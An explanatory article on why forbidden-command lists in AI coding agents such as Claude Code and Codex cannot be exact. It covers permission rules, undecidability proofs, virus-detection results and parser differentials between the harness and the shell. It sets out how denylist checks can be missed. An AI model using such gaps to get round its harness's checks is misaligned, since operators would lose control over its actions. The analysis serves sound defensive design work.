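# Why forbidden-pattern lists cannot fully constrain what an AI agent does

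## What is a denylist, and where does it sit in an AI agent?

A denylist is a list of patterns describing requests that a piece of software must refuse. The software allows any request that matches none of them. Mail filters, firewalls and antivirus programs have used denylists for decades. Denylists now also restrict many AI agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop to pursue a goal. An agent can edit files, run programs and send data over a network on someone's behalf. Whoever runs it will usually want to forbid some of these actions, and listing the forbidden commands is an obvious way to do so.

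Denylists are most visible in coding agents that run in a terminal, the text window where people type commands to a computer. Two of these agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, let users write rules about which commands may run. A user who writes such a rule normally cares about an outcome, such as not losing files, but the rule is a piece of text that is compared with commands. Whether that text can cover the whole outcome depends first on where in the agent the comparison takes place.

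### One tool call, from the model to the disk

Without tools, a language model can only respond with text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that receives its tool calls, checks them and carries them out. A tool call is a structured request for an action, which the model writes as text. An example from Codex in Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) names the tool `shell` and supplies a command (`cat README.md`, which displays a file) and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The model then either makes another tool call or answers the user. A single turn may contain hundreds of calls, according to Bolin.

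A shell is the program behind a terminal. It takes a line of text, works out which program the line names and with what arguments, and starts that program. Bash is a widely used shell on Linux, and `rm` is the standard command for deleting files. Suppose, then, that an agent is tidying a folder and the model decides to delete an old file:

1. The model generates a tool call that contains the text `rm old-notes.txt`.
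2. The harness compares that text with its rules and either refuses the call, asks a person, or lets it pass.
3. If the call passes, the harness gives the text to the shell.
4. The shell splits the text into a program name and an argument, fills in any variables or abbreviations, and starts `rm`.
5. `rm` calls the operating system, which removes the file if the user's account has the right to remove it.
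6. The harness sends any output, or an error message, back to the model.

The denylist check therefore happens before the shell has read the line, so it can examine only the text of the command. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), a study of denylists in terminal agents, treats this check as the only point that can stop a harmful command, because the shell and the programs it starts carry out whatever the check allows. The operating system also checks account rights, but the agent normally runs under the account of the person who started it. Anthropic writes that Claude can do anything that person can do from the command line. The exception is an agent running in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a process can read, write or reach.

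### Patterns

A rule can name one exact command, but someone who wants to forbid deletion cannot write a separate rule for every file, so rules can also use wildcards. In the Claude Code rule `Bash(rm *)`, `Bash` names the tool and `rm *` is the pattern, where `*` stands for any text. The rule matches both `rm old-notes.txt` and `rm -r drafts`. The space before `*` affects what a rule matches. `Bash(ls *)` does not match `lsof`, a different program whose name begins with the same letters, but `Bash(ls*)` matches both `ls` and `lsof`.

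A regular expression is a richer kind of pattern that can specify alternatives, repetition and position. For example, `^(rm|rmdir) ` matches any text that begins with `rm` or `rmdir` followed by a space (`^` marks the start of the text and `|` separates the alternatives). Claude Code's Bash rules use wildcards, but a user can put regular expressions in a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call. Codex uses prefix rules, which, according to OpenAI, list the opening words of a command and can include several alternatives for any position.

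A rule in any of these notations gives a yes or no answer about a piece of text. Chen and Lin write a deny rule as a function *r*(*c*, *a*) that takes a command *c* and its arguments *a* and returns true or false. A denylist *L* blocks the command if *r*(*c*, *a*) is true for at least one rule *r* in *L*. Their analysis does not depend on how a rule computes its result. The denylist allows any command for which every rule returns false, including commands that the person who wrote the list never considered.

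Before matching a line against its rules, Claude Code splits it at the symbols that join commands, such as `&&` and `;`, and checks each part. A deny rule is triggered if any part matches, whereas the line runs without a prompt only if every part has permission. Claude Code also strips a fixed set of wrappers, so a rule about `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, still matches `timeout 30 npm test`, which adds a time limit. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks for approval rather than treating the command as read-only.

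### Deny, ask and allow

Deny rules rarely stand alone. A small Claude Code configuration might look like this:

```json
"permissions": {
  "deny":  ["Bash(rm *)"],
  "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
  "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"]
}
```

With these settings, Claude Code refuses `rm` commands, asks the user before running `git push` (which uploads code to a shared server), and runs the tests without asking. The allow rules form an allowlist, the opposite of a denylist. The harness permits any action that matches the list and either refuses everything else or refers it to a person.

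Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is narrower. In Anthropic's example, a user denies `aws *`, which covers every command of the program that controls Amazon's cloud services, and allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists what is in storage. Claude Code still blocks the listing, because an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. Settings can come from an organisation, a project and an individual user at once, and a denial in any of them overrides permission in the others. In some set-ups, however, an add-on that the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

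Many commands match no rule, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that their handling depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking and asks the user about most others. In auto mode, which recent versions start in, a second model reviews the action instead. Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. For developers who build their own agents on the same software, Anthropic lists six steps for each call: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, permission mode, allow rules and finally a function the developer writes. Deny rules still apply to a call that a hook has approved.

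OpenAI's Codex similarly gives prohibitions priority by applying the strictest decision when several rules match one command, with `forbidden` above `prompt` and `prompt` above `allow`. Chen and Lin find the three-list arrangement in various terminal agents and call the denylist its load-bearing component. They reason that because people approve 93% of requests, the ask list works almost like a second allow list, and only the denylist reliably stops anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. The argument is weaker when a model answers the requests instead of a tired person, though even then Claude Code applies its deny rules before the model decides.

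### Removing a tool, blocking a pattern, giving an instruction

In Claude Code, the deny rules `Bash` and `Bash(rm *)` take effect at different points. The bare name `Bash` removes the shell tool from what Claude Code presents to the model, so the model cannot call it and the harness has no command text to check. The pattern `Bash(rm *)` leaves the shell available, and Claude Code blocks matching calls when the model attempts them.

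Removing the tool avoids the problem of recognising bad commands, but most users of a coding agent would not accept the loss, since an agent with no shell cannot run the tests. Removing a tool also blocks only one way of producing an effect. Anthropic points out that controlling the tool that fetches web pages does not keep an agent off the network while it still has a shell.

Both kinds of rule differ from an instruction. A user can write "never delete anything outside this folder" in the prompt, or in the file of standing project instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of a session. This influences what the model attempts but doesn't change what the harness permits, because the harness, not the model, enforces the permission rules. In auto mode, the reviewing model does take the user's stated limits into account, but it rereads them from the conversation each time, so a limit can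 be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users to add a deny rule if they need a hard guarantee.

That guarantee covers only text that matches the denylist. The harness will block such text every time, however persuasive the model's reasons or confused its state.

### The text of a command and its effect

The rule "the agent must not delete any file outside the project folder" concerns an effect, which is what an action changes or reveals in the world, as distinct from the text that requests it. Chen and Lin make this distinction precise by treating an operation as a function *o* on the states of a machine. A command performs *o* if running it takes the machine from state *s* to state *o*(*s*). Two commands with very different text therefore perform the same operation if they make the same change.

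A command's text does not determine its effect, and many different commands can have the same effect. The command `rm notes.txt` can delete a project file or somebody's private file, depending on which folder the shell is working in. The operating system also lets every program delete files, and many do, including installers, backup tools and scripts that clear up temporary files.

The simplest attempt to put the example into a denylist is `Bash(rm *)`. It does this:

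| What the agent runs | Effect | Outcome under the list | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` on a file outside the project | a forbidden deletion | refusal | correct |
| `rm` on a file inside the project | a permitted deletion | refusal | over-blocking |
| another program that deletes a file outside the project | a forbidden deletion | passes | a gap |
| `ls`, which lists files | no deletion | passes | correct |

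An action is a command text together with the state of the machine it runs on. Let *F* be the set of all actions that have the forbidden effect, and let *B* be the set of actions that the list blocks. The list is **complete** if it blocks every action in *F* (*F* ⊆ *B*). It **over-blocks** if it blocks any action outside *F*. It is **exact** if it is complete and never over-blocks (*B* = *F*).

A denylist whose only pattern is `*` is complete but leaves the agent unable to run anything, while an empty list never over-blocks. Useful lists fall between these extremes, and the people who write them have a reason to keep them short, since an over-general list, as Chen and Lin observe, blocks too much harmless work. Narrowing a pattern to particular folders does not help much either. Anthropic warns that Bash patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments are fragile.

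Claude Code has a built-in check similar to the running example. It looks for `rm` and `rmdir` commands (`rmdir` deletes empty folders) aimed at what Anthropic calls critical paths, such as the root of the file system, the user's home folder and the working folder. It also searches commands nested inside other commands. No allow rule can approve a command that the check recognises. But Anthropic states that the check can miss some commands, and that other approved commands can delete the same folders because the check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`.

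Anthropic says that a Bash deny or ask rule written by a user covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule matches the text the model writes, so it may miss the same program started in a different form. Chen and Lin found similar gaps in most of the 1,709 real lists they tested.

### Why people use denylists anyway

A denylist takes almost no effort to use. It is a few lines in a settings file that a team can keep alongside its code, and a colleague can read it in a minute and object to any line. It rarely interrupts ordinary work.

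The alternatives to a denylist require more effort from people. Frequent permission prompts lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The same article describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts. In that mode, a deny rule is one of the few checks still running.

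*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, includes the instructor's own denylist configuration. It automatically approves every shell command except those matching about twenty patterns for classic disasters, such as wiping the home folder or reformatting a disk. The slides describe these patterns as guardrails against accidents. The instructor, who keeps copies of all important work on another machine and habitually reviews every change, accepts the risk for those reasons but tells students not to start with this configuration, because the list cannot block commands it does not match.

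## Could a denylist ever be exactly right?

An exact denylist would block every action that has the forbidden effect and nothing else. No such list exists for an agent that has a shell. Anyone who finds a gap can add a rule to close it, but adding rules this way will never produce an exact list. This limit follows from a theorem about computers in general, so better wildcards or a better product would not remove it. The theorem still allows lists that block every forbidden action but also some harmless ones, and lists that are right about nearly every command an agent runs.

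The theorem concerns programs, and a shell command can be any program. Bash has variables, conditions and loops, and a single line can run a script that the agent wrote earlier. A language needs very little to be fully general. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* describes a machine with only three instructions: add one to a stored number, subtract one from it, and jump to another place in the program if a stored number is zero. With unlimited memory, programs built from these instructions can do anything a computer does.

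In the running example, the agent must not delete any file outside the project folder. Whether a script does so depends partly on the machine's state, so we fix one state and give the checker a full description of it, which is far more information than a harness gets from a line of text. *F* is the set of scripts that delete a file outside the project folder when they start in that state. An exact checker would be an algorithm that always finishes and returns "yes" for every script in *F* and "no" for every other script.

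### The halting problem

The halting problem is to tell from a program's description whether it will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

Running a program and waiting can confirm that it finishes, but can't show that it will run forever, because a program still running after any number of steps might stop at the next one. Watching for repetition can identify some programs that never finish, since a machine that returns to exactly the same memory contents and the same instruction will repeat that loop forever. But as Evans points out, a program can also run forever without repeating itself, for example by writing one more symbol into unlimited memory at every step.

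Turing's argument rules out every method of deciding whether any given program halts, not just the two that failed. Suppose a program HALTS takes the description of any program, always finishes, and correctly outputs true if that program halts and false if it doesn't. Someone could then write a program *C* that runs HALTS on the description of *C*, then loops forever if the output is true and stops if it is false. Either way HALTS is wrong about *C*, so HALTS cannot exist.

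The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives a precise version that does not rely on a program containing its own description. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let *h*(*i*, *n*) be 1 if program *i* halts on input *n*, and 0 if it does not. The theorem states that no program computes *h*:

1. Suppose that some program does compute *h*. Then there is also a program *g* that, on input *x*, outputs 0 if *h*(*x*, *x*) = 0 and runs forever otherwise.
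2. Since the numbering includes every program, *g* has a number, *j*.
3. On input *j*, *g* halts exactly when *h*(*j*, *j*) = 0, which means exactly when program *j* does not halt on input *j*.
4. Program *j* is *g*. So *g* halts on *j* exactly when it does not, a contradiction.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if, like this one, no algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

### Rice's theorem

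Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the undecidability of the halting problem to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour, which any two programs must share if they compute the same function. Whether a script contains the letters `rm` is a property of its text, so a pattern can check it directly. An *index set* is a set of program numbers that, if it contains the number of one program, also contains the numbers of all other programs that compute the same function. The theorem states that every index set is undecidable except the empty set and the set of all numbers.

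Rice's theorem does not quite fit the running example as it stands, because it is about the values a program computes, and a script can delete a file and then run forever without producing any value. A direct proof avoids this problem.

### A perfect deletion checker would solve the halting problem

The proof is a reduction, meaning that it turns a solution of one problem into a solution of another. Let *P* be any program at all. From *P*, build a script *S* with two steps:

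1. Run *P*, but redirect everything it does to files into a temporary copy of the disk, and discard the copy when *P* finishes.
2. Delete one particular file outside the project folder.

The script *S* reaches the second step only if *P* finishes, so *S* has the forbidden effect exactly when *P* halts. Suppose someone had an exact deletion checker, one that always finishes and is always right. They could find out whether any program *P* halts by mechanically building *S* and giving it to the checker. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

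The temporary copy makes *P* harmless. Without it, *P* might itself delete a file outside the project and then run forever. The checker would then correctly return "yes" even though *P* never halts, and the reduction would fail. Evans uses the same fix in a proof about viruses, where a shadow file system receives every change the first program makes.

For example, suppose *P* searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stops when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. The script deletes the file if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true, so a checker that judged this script correctly would settle the conjecture.

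The deletion command is plainly visible at the end of this script, so a crude rule that refused every script containing a deletion command would catch it. Among scripts of this form, the rule would over-block only those in which *P* runs forever and the deletion never happens, and few people would want to run those. The reduction proves that exactness is impossible, but the cases it uses can be blocked with little loss.

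### Infinitely many mistakes

Although no algorithm can decide whether any given script is in *F*, a computer could generate all the members of *F*. It would run the first script for one step, then the first two scripts for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, with every script in its own copy of the machine. Whenever a script deleted a file outside the project, the computer would print that script, so every forbidden script would eventually appear. Mathematicians call a set with such a procedure computably enumerable. The procedure is useless as a checker, because a script that has not appeared may be harmless or may not have reached its forbidden deletion yet.

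No procedure of this kind can list all the harmless scripts. Emil Post proved in 1944, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a set is decidable exactly when both the set and its complement are computably enumerable. If both can be enumerated, running the two procedures side by side decides any item, because it must eventually turn up in one of them. A procedure that listed all the harmless scripts would therefore make *F* decidable, which it is not.

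Let *B* be the set of scripts that a denylist blocks. *B* must be decidable, because the harness has to reach a result before each command runs. Suppose the list never over-blocks, so that *B* contains only forbidden scripts. Then the list must miss infinitely many forbidden scripts. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them, and the longer list would be exact. It would also still be decidable, because a computer can look up any finite number of entries, but a list that is both exact and decidable is impossible. A new wildcard rule may cover infinitely many of the missing scripts, but the result is another decidable list, so the same argument applies.

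The same reasoning works for a complete list. If it blocked only finitely many harmless scripts, someone could add an exception for each and get an exact list, which is impossible. So every complete list blocks infinitely many harmless scripts. A list that errs in both directions must also make infinitely many errors in total. The argument still applies if the checker can refer hard cases to a person. Suppose it returns "yes", "no" or "ask", and every "yes" and "no" is correct. It must then return "ask" for infinitely many scripts, because otherwise someone could make it exact by adding the finitely many missing answers.

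This holds for any checker that is an algorithm that always finishes, whether it uses wildcards, regular expressions or a detailed analysis of the program. But knowing that a list misses infinitely many scripts tells us little about how bad the list is, because a programmer can turn any program into infinitely many equivalent ones by padding it with steps that add a number and subtract it again. The missed scripts may include some that people would write every day, or only ones that nobody would ever write.

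### Proofs from the study of computer viruses

Researchers studying computer viruses ran into the same obstacle in the 1980s. Cohen (1984) argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no procedure can recognise every virus, and Cohen (1987) set out the proof in *Computer Viruses* with an example program. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, perhaps in a changed form.

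The proof follows Turing's pattern. Suppose a procedure *D* returns true for every virus and false for every other program. Consider a program that runs *D* on itself and infects another program only if *D* returns false. If *D* returns true, the program infects nothing and is not a virus. If *D* returns false, the program infects another program and is a virus. *D* is wrong in both cases. The same argument applies to the running example if deletion replaces infection.

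Cohen's original argument has a small gap, and *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur credits Franz Steinparz with noticing it in 1991. The test program runs *D*, so if *D* is itself a virus, the test program infects something by running it. *D* can then correctly return true, so the argument covers only detectors that are not viruses. Cohen had already closed the gap in 1989 with a reduction from the halting problem. This is the method used above for deletion, where the script never runs the checker.

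Cohen also proved in his 1987 paper that program equivalence is undecidable. This matters for denylists because their writers may naturally want to forbid a command "and anything equivalent to it". Suppose a procedure could tell whether any two programs are equivalent, and two programs each run it on the pair of them. If it returns "equivalent", the first program prints 1 and the second prints 0. If it returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave alike. The procedure is wrong in both cases.

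Cohen's theorem shows that every detector misjudges some program, but it leaves open whether each virus could have its own accurate detector. David Chess and Steve White proved in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) that at least one virus has no such detector. As Selçuk and colleagues describe the proof, the virus rewrites its own code as it spreads. Each version contains a subroutine, applies it to itself, and spreads only if the subroutine returns false. The subroutine changes from version to version and can become any program, so for any proposed detector of this virus, some version contains that detector as its subroutine. If the detector returns true for that version, the version does not spread, and the detector has raised a false alarm. If it returns false, the version spreads, and the detector has missed it.

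So even someone who has a sample of this virus and understands it completely cannot write an exact detector for it. The result holds even if the detector may give any answer for programs that carry some other virus. It does not rule out a detector that catches every version but raises some false alarms.

### Short programs and the cost of an answer

All the proofs so far allow programs unlimited time and memory. In *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (2003), Spinellis drops that assumption and considers a narrower task than Cohen's: deciding whether a particular program descends from a known virus of limited length that changes as it copies itself. This question is decidable, but answering it can take a very large amount of computation.

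The proof is a reduction from satisfiability, a standard hard problem in computer science. A formula combines *N* variables, each true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". The problem is to decide whether any choice of values makes the formula true. There are 2^*N* choices, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as *N* grows. With 100 variables, there are more than 10^30 choices.

Spinellis describes an abstract virus that consists of three parts: a copying rule, a recorded result that starts as false, and a counter that starts at 0. Each new generation reads the binary digits of the counter as values for the variables, evaluates the formula, changes the recorded result to true if the formula came out true, and adds one to the counter. Once the result is true it stays true. For the formula (*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀, the generations run as follows:

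| Counter | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | Formula | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

The counter is then 4, which is 2^2, and the recorded result is true. In general, the virus has a descendant with the result "true" and the counter at 2^*N* exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula. A detector that quickly and reliably tells whether that program is a descendant would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

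Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for a very large class of other problems. Selçuk and colleagues note that people usually take NP-completeness to mean that no efficient solution exists for the worst case, though typical cases may be easy.

In the same paper, Spinellis shows that a detector can avoid the difficulty if it may raise false alarms. It need only flag every program that contains the copying rule, regardless of the recorded result and the counter. This also flags programs that are not descendants of the virus, but the check takes time proportional to the length of the program. This is perhaps the most useful of the theorems for someone writing a denylist, because it links the time a check takes to the requirement that it never block something it should allow.

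### How far undecidability reaches

A complete denylist is possible, since the pattern `*` blocks everything. The theorems don't show how much useful work a less extreme complete list would have to block. They guarantee that it would block infinitely many harmless scripts, but these could all be as worthless as a script that hangs before its last step. In practice, a complete list would block much of a coding agent's useful work, because the agent's everyday commands start installers, build tools and tests, any of which could delete a file.

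Cohen was more pessimistic about this kind of caution and argued that imprecise protection makes a system less and less usable over time. The argument concerns systems that track where information came from and restrict each result as tightly as its most restricted source, so restrictions can only accumulate. Cohen's conclusion does not apply to denylists, because their rules change only when somebody edits them.

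Real computers also have finite memory, and the halting problem is decidable in principle for a finite machine. The repetition method works because a machine with finitely many configurations must either stop or repeat one. But the check is impractical because there are so many configurations. Evans gives the example of a very simple computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2^131,072 possible memory states, a number with 39,457 digits.

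A time limit helps more. If the harness stops every command after 30 seconds, a checker only has to determine whether the script deletes a file outside the project within that time, which it can do by running the script for 30 seconds in an exact copy of the machine. This requires running everything twice and keeping a copy that matches the original in every respect the script might depend on. Spinellis's theorem gives reason to doubt that a clever analysis of the script's text could always replace the trial run. Evans also observes that the impossibility proofs concern judging a program in advance, and do not rule out software that stops a forbidden act as the program attempts it.

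The proofs also assume a language in which scripts can express any computation, and a weaker language can make the question easy. Cohen gives the example of a system whose only function is to display a file, so no command can modify anything. He thought this might suit mail or a fixed database but certainly not software development, where people need to run the programs they write. Limiting a system to a fixed set of functions doesn't protect it if one of them is an interpreter for a general-purpose language such as LISP or Basic.

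If every script is guaranteed to finish, a checker can determine what one script will do in one state, again by running it in a copy. But a user who approves a script for repeated use needs to know what it will do with every input, and the guarantee isn't enough to make that decidable. Rice proved that questions about all the outputs of a program remain undecidable even for programs that always return a result. They remain undecidable even for the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they begin.

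Finally, undecidability means that no checker can be right about every script, but a checker may still be right about almost all the commands that an agent runs. Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool by Christodorescu and colleagues that looks for given kinds of malicious behaviour in a program, which is an undecidable problem. The tool recognised all 14 variants of two families of email worm but missed seven variants of a third because of a limitation in the prototype. It raised no false alarms on the 97.78% of harmless programs that it could disassemble. The test covered only 21 worms, but it shows that an undecidable problem can have many easy instances.

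Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) take a much stricter view in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. They write that "good enough" solutions to undecidable problems are in practice "doomed to frustration and failure", because no amount of testing removes all the bugs and the detection tools become overwhelmingly complex. They advise avoiding such problems at the design stage by giving each component an input language that a program can fully decide. Their evidence comes from network protocols and file formats, where attackers choose the inputs. That probably explains most of their disagreement with Evans, who accepts a detector that is right nearly all the time. An error rate over ordinary commands is a fair measure of a list that guards against accidents, but a poor measure of one that faces someone looking for the exceptions. The proofs do not show how hard those exceptions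 are to find in practice either.

The rule `Bash(rm *)`, however, misses another program that deletes files because nobody has written a rule for that program. Undecidability does not explain this gap, since anyone who has read the program's manual can tell what it does.

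## Why can the checker and the program read the same input differently?

A denylist can also fail on a program that it has a rule for. To apply `Bash(rm *)`, the harness must work out which programs a command line will start. The shell then parses the same line with different code. If the results differ, the harness may miss an `rm` that the shell then runs.

A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of its input. When two programs interpret the structure of the same input differently, security researchers call this a parser differential. Neither program has to crash or report an error, so a differential can go unnoticed for years.

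A well-known example involves X.509 certificates, which browsers use to identify websites. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority confirms that the applicant controls the web address named in it. A browser later compares that name with the address it is visiting. In 2009 Dan Kaminsky, Meredith Patterson and Len Sassaman found that programs disagreed about how to read these names. As Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues explain in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), some programs stopped at a special character inside a name while others read past it. If a certificate contained several names, the encryption library OpenSSL returned only the first, but Internet Explorer also accepted later ones. Until developers fixed these faults years ago, an attacker could prove control of one address to an authority and receive a certificate that a browser would accept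 for another, such as a bank's.

The same article discusses a 1998 paper by Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham on systems that watch network traffic for attacks. Both the monitoring system and the computer it protects have to reassemble messages from packets. Ptacek and Newsham showed that the two could get different messages from the same packets. A harness is in much the same position as the monitoring system, since it looks for bad patterns in text that another program will interpret.

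### Inputs as languages

Sassaman, Patterson, Sergey Bratus and Anna Shubina proposed a general account of such failures, now known as language-theoretic security or LangSec. In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a set of rules that generates them. A program's valid inputs form a language. Under LangSec, developers should write a simple grammar for that language, and the program should check the whole input against the grammar before acting on any part of it.

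Programmers usually write input checks by hand, and often use regular expressions to ban bad inputs. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes how one such ban failed in a Thales module that may be in billions of devices. The module refused requests for certain file paths, but the check was written only for paths in the normal form. A path with a small irregularity passed the check, and later code ignored the irregularity and treated the path as the forbidden one. If the module had first rejected every malformed path, the list of forbidden paths would have needed to handle only the inputs its author had in mind.

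For a denylist, LangSec recommends first rejecting any input that is not well formed, then looking for forbidden patterns. The difficulty of the first step depends on the input language.

### Nested brackets

A regular expression, in the mathematical sense, can describe exactly those languages that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton reads its input one character at a time and has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It cannot recognise balanced brackets, where every opening bracket has a matching closing one and nesting can go to any depth. The proof needs only counting:

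1. Suppose an automaton with *k* states accepts every balanced string of brackets and rejects every other string. Record its state after 0, 1, 2, and so on up to *k* opening brackets.
2. This gives *k* + 1 records but only *k* states, so the automaton is in the same state after *i* opening brackets as after some larger number *j*.
3. Now add *i* closing brackets. If the string began with *i* opening brackets, it is balanced, so the automaton must accept it.
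4. If the string began with *j* opening brackets, the automaton was in the same state and therefore accepts this string too. But *j* − *i* brackets are still open, so the automaton is wrong.

A finite automaton can match nested brackets if their depth is limited. In *Seventy Years of Parsing* (2026), Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith build one with a state for every possible sequence of unclosed brackets. For three kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of ten, it needs 88,573 states, plus one for rejected strings. Adding a stack is simpler and works at any depth. The machine puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives. A finite automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton.

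Shell commands nest in the same way, because one command can contain another whose output the shell inserts into the line. A regular expression can find the letters `rm` anywhere in a line, but it cannot tell, at every depth of nesting, whether they start a program or are part of a quoted message. A rule based on one will therefore either block every line containing `rm`, including harmless lines that merely mention it, or sometimes misjudge which lines to block.

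There are ways around this limit. The regular expressions in many programming languages have extra features that go beyond finite automata, so the proof does not cover them. Claude Code's wildcards are weaker than regular expressions, but Anthropic says its deny rules also apply to commands nested inside other commands or loop bodies. Claude Code's own parser has to find those commands first, so the rules can miss a command if that parser interprets the input differently from the shell's.

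### Classes of language

In the 1950s, Noam Chomsky sorted languages by the kind of grammar needed to generate them. The table below uses his four classes and adds a later one, the deterministic context-free languages. Each class contains all the classes above it. *Membership* is the question of whether a given string belongs to a language, *equivalence* is whether two descriptions define the same language, and *inclusion* is whether every string in one language is also in another.

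| Class | Machine that recognises it | Membership | Equivalence | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | finite automaton | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | pushdown automaton that never has a choice of moves | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Context-free | pushdown automaton that may have a choice of moves | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
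| Context-sensitive | Turing machine with memory proportional to the length of the input | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine (a general computer with unlimited memory) | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

"Recursively enumerable" is an older name for "computably enumerable". This class contains all the other classes, so some of its languages are decidable. An "undecidable" entry means only that no single algorithm works for the whole class.

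Most of these entries are in standard textbooks, but people long disagreed about whether the equivalence of deterministic context-free languages is decidable. The University of Iowa's *Summary of Language Decision Problems* (2001) lists it as undecidable, although Géraud Sénizergues had already proved it decidable in work that won the Gödel Prize. The best known bound on the running time is extremely large.

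Inclusion is undecidable for the same class. According to the Iowa table, no algorithm can tell whether two deterministic context-free languages have any string in common. Lucas and colleagues note that the complement of such a language, meaning all the strings outside it, is also deterministic context-free. *L*₁ and *L*₂ have no string in common exactly when *L*₁ is included in the complement of *L*₂, so an algorithm for inclusion could also tell whether two of these languages share a string, which is impossible.

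Let *S* be the set of lines that the shell reads as starting `rm`, and *M* the set of lines that a denylist's rules match. The rules catch every use of `rm` only if *S* ⊆ *M*. If *M* is regular and *S* is context-free, an algorithm can check this, because the lines in *S* but outside *M* form a context-free language, and there is a simple test for whether such a language is empty. At the LangSec workshop (2026), Eric Alata and Pierre-François Gimenez presented faster algorithms for combining context-free and regular languages in this way. One use is detecting injection vulnerabilities. Someone who designed a context-free command language could therefore prove that a pattern covers everything it should, but the shell's language is not context-free.

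### Comparing two parsers

Parsers are programs, and program equivalence is undecidable, so no algorithm can tell for every pair of parsers whether they are equivalent. LangSec researchers try to avoid this obstacle by comparing grammars instead and using tools to generate each parser from its grammar. An algorithm can decide whether any two deterministic context-free grammars are equivalent, but no algorithm can do this for all context-free grammars.

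If both parsers always finish, a tester who tries every string in order of length will eventually find one on which they differ, if one exists. But if the tester hasn't found one yet, the parsers may be equivalent or the tester may not have searched long enough. In practice, testers instead generate inputs that are likely to cause trouble and compare the parsers' results, which is called differential testing.

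Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas of Columbia University reported one such test at the 2026 workshop. Pickle is a Python format for saving data, often machine-learning models. Pickle files can carry harmful code, so some websites scan them before offering them for download. Pickle has no specification, and Python includes three separate implementations of it. Applegate and Kellas found 14 new discrepancies between the three. Four of these could let a harmful file past scanning tools like those at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. They disclosed all 14 to the Python Software Foundation.

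Two parsers can interpret the same string differently even if their grammars generate exactly the same language. One might read 8 − 4 − 2 as (8 − 4) − 2, which is 2, and another as 8 − (4 − 2), which is 6. Lucas and colleagues consider a stronger condition, structural equivalence, which requires two grammars to assign the same structure to every string. Structural equivalence is decidable for all context-free grammars, although whether two grammars generate the same language is not. It is also closer to what a harness needs, since the harness must agree with the shell about what each command means as well as which commands are valid. However, the decidability result applies to grammars, which handwritten parsers often lack.

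### Why shell scripts are hard to parse

*Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) gives the most detailed account of the shell's grammar. It came from a project to verify the scripts that run when Debian, a version of Linux, installs or removes software. The paper explains why it was difficult to build a static parser, which finds a script's structure without running it. It covers POSIX shell, the standard language that Bash and similar shells extend.

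For most programming languages, a parser first splits the text into words using regular expressions and then fits the words into a grammar. A shell parser can't separate these steps, because how it classifies a word depends on where the word appears. The word `for` begins a loop where a command can start, but in `ls for` it is a file name. The parser therefore has to classify the words while it works out the structure. The end of a line also has four different meanings, depending on where it occurs.

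A script can also contain a here-document, a block of text that continues until a marker chosen by the script's author appears again. Lucas and colleagues show that no context-free grammar can describe this construction in general, because the grammar would have to check that the second marker is an exact copy of the first.

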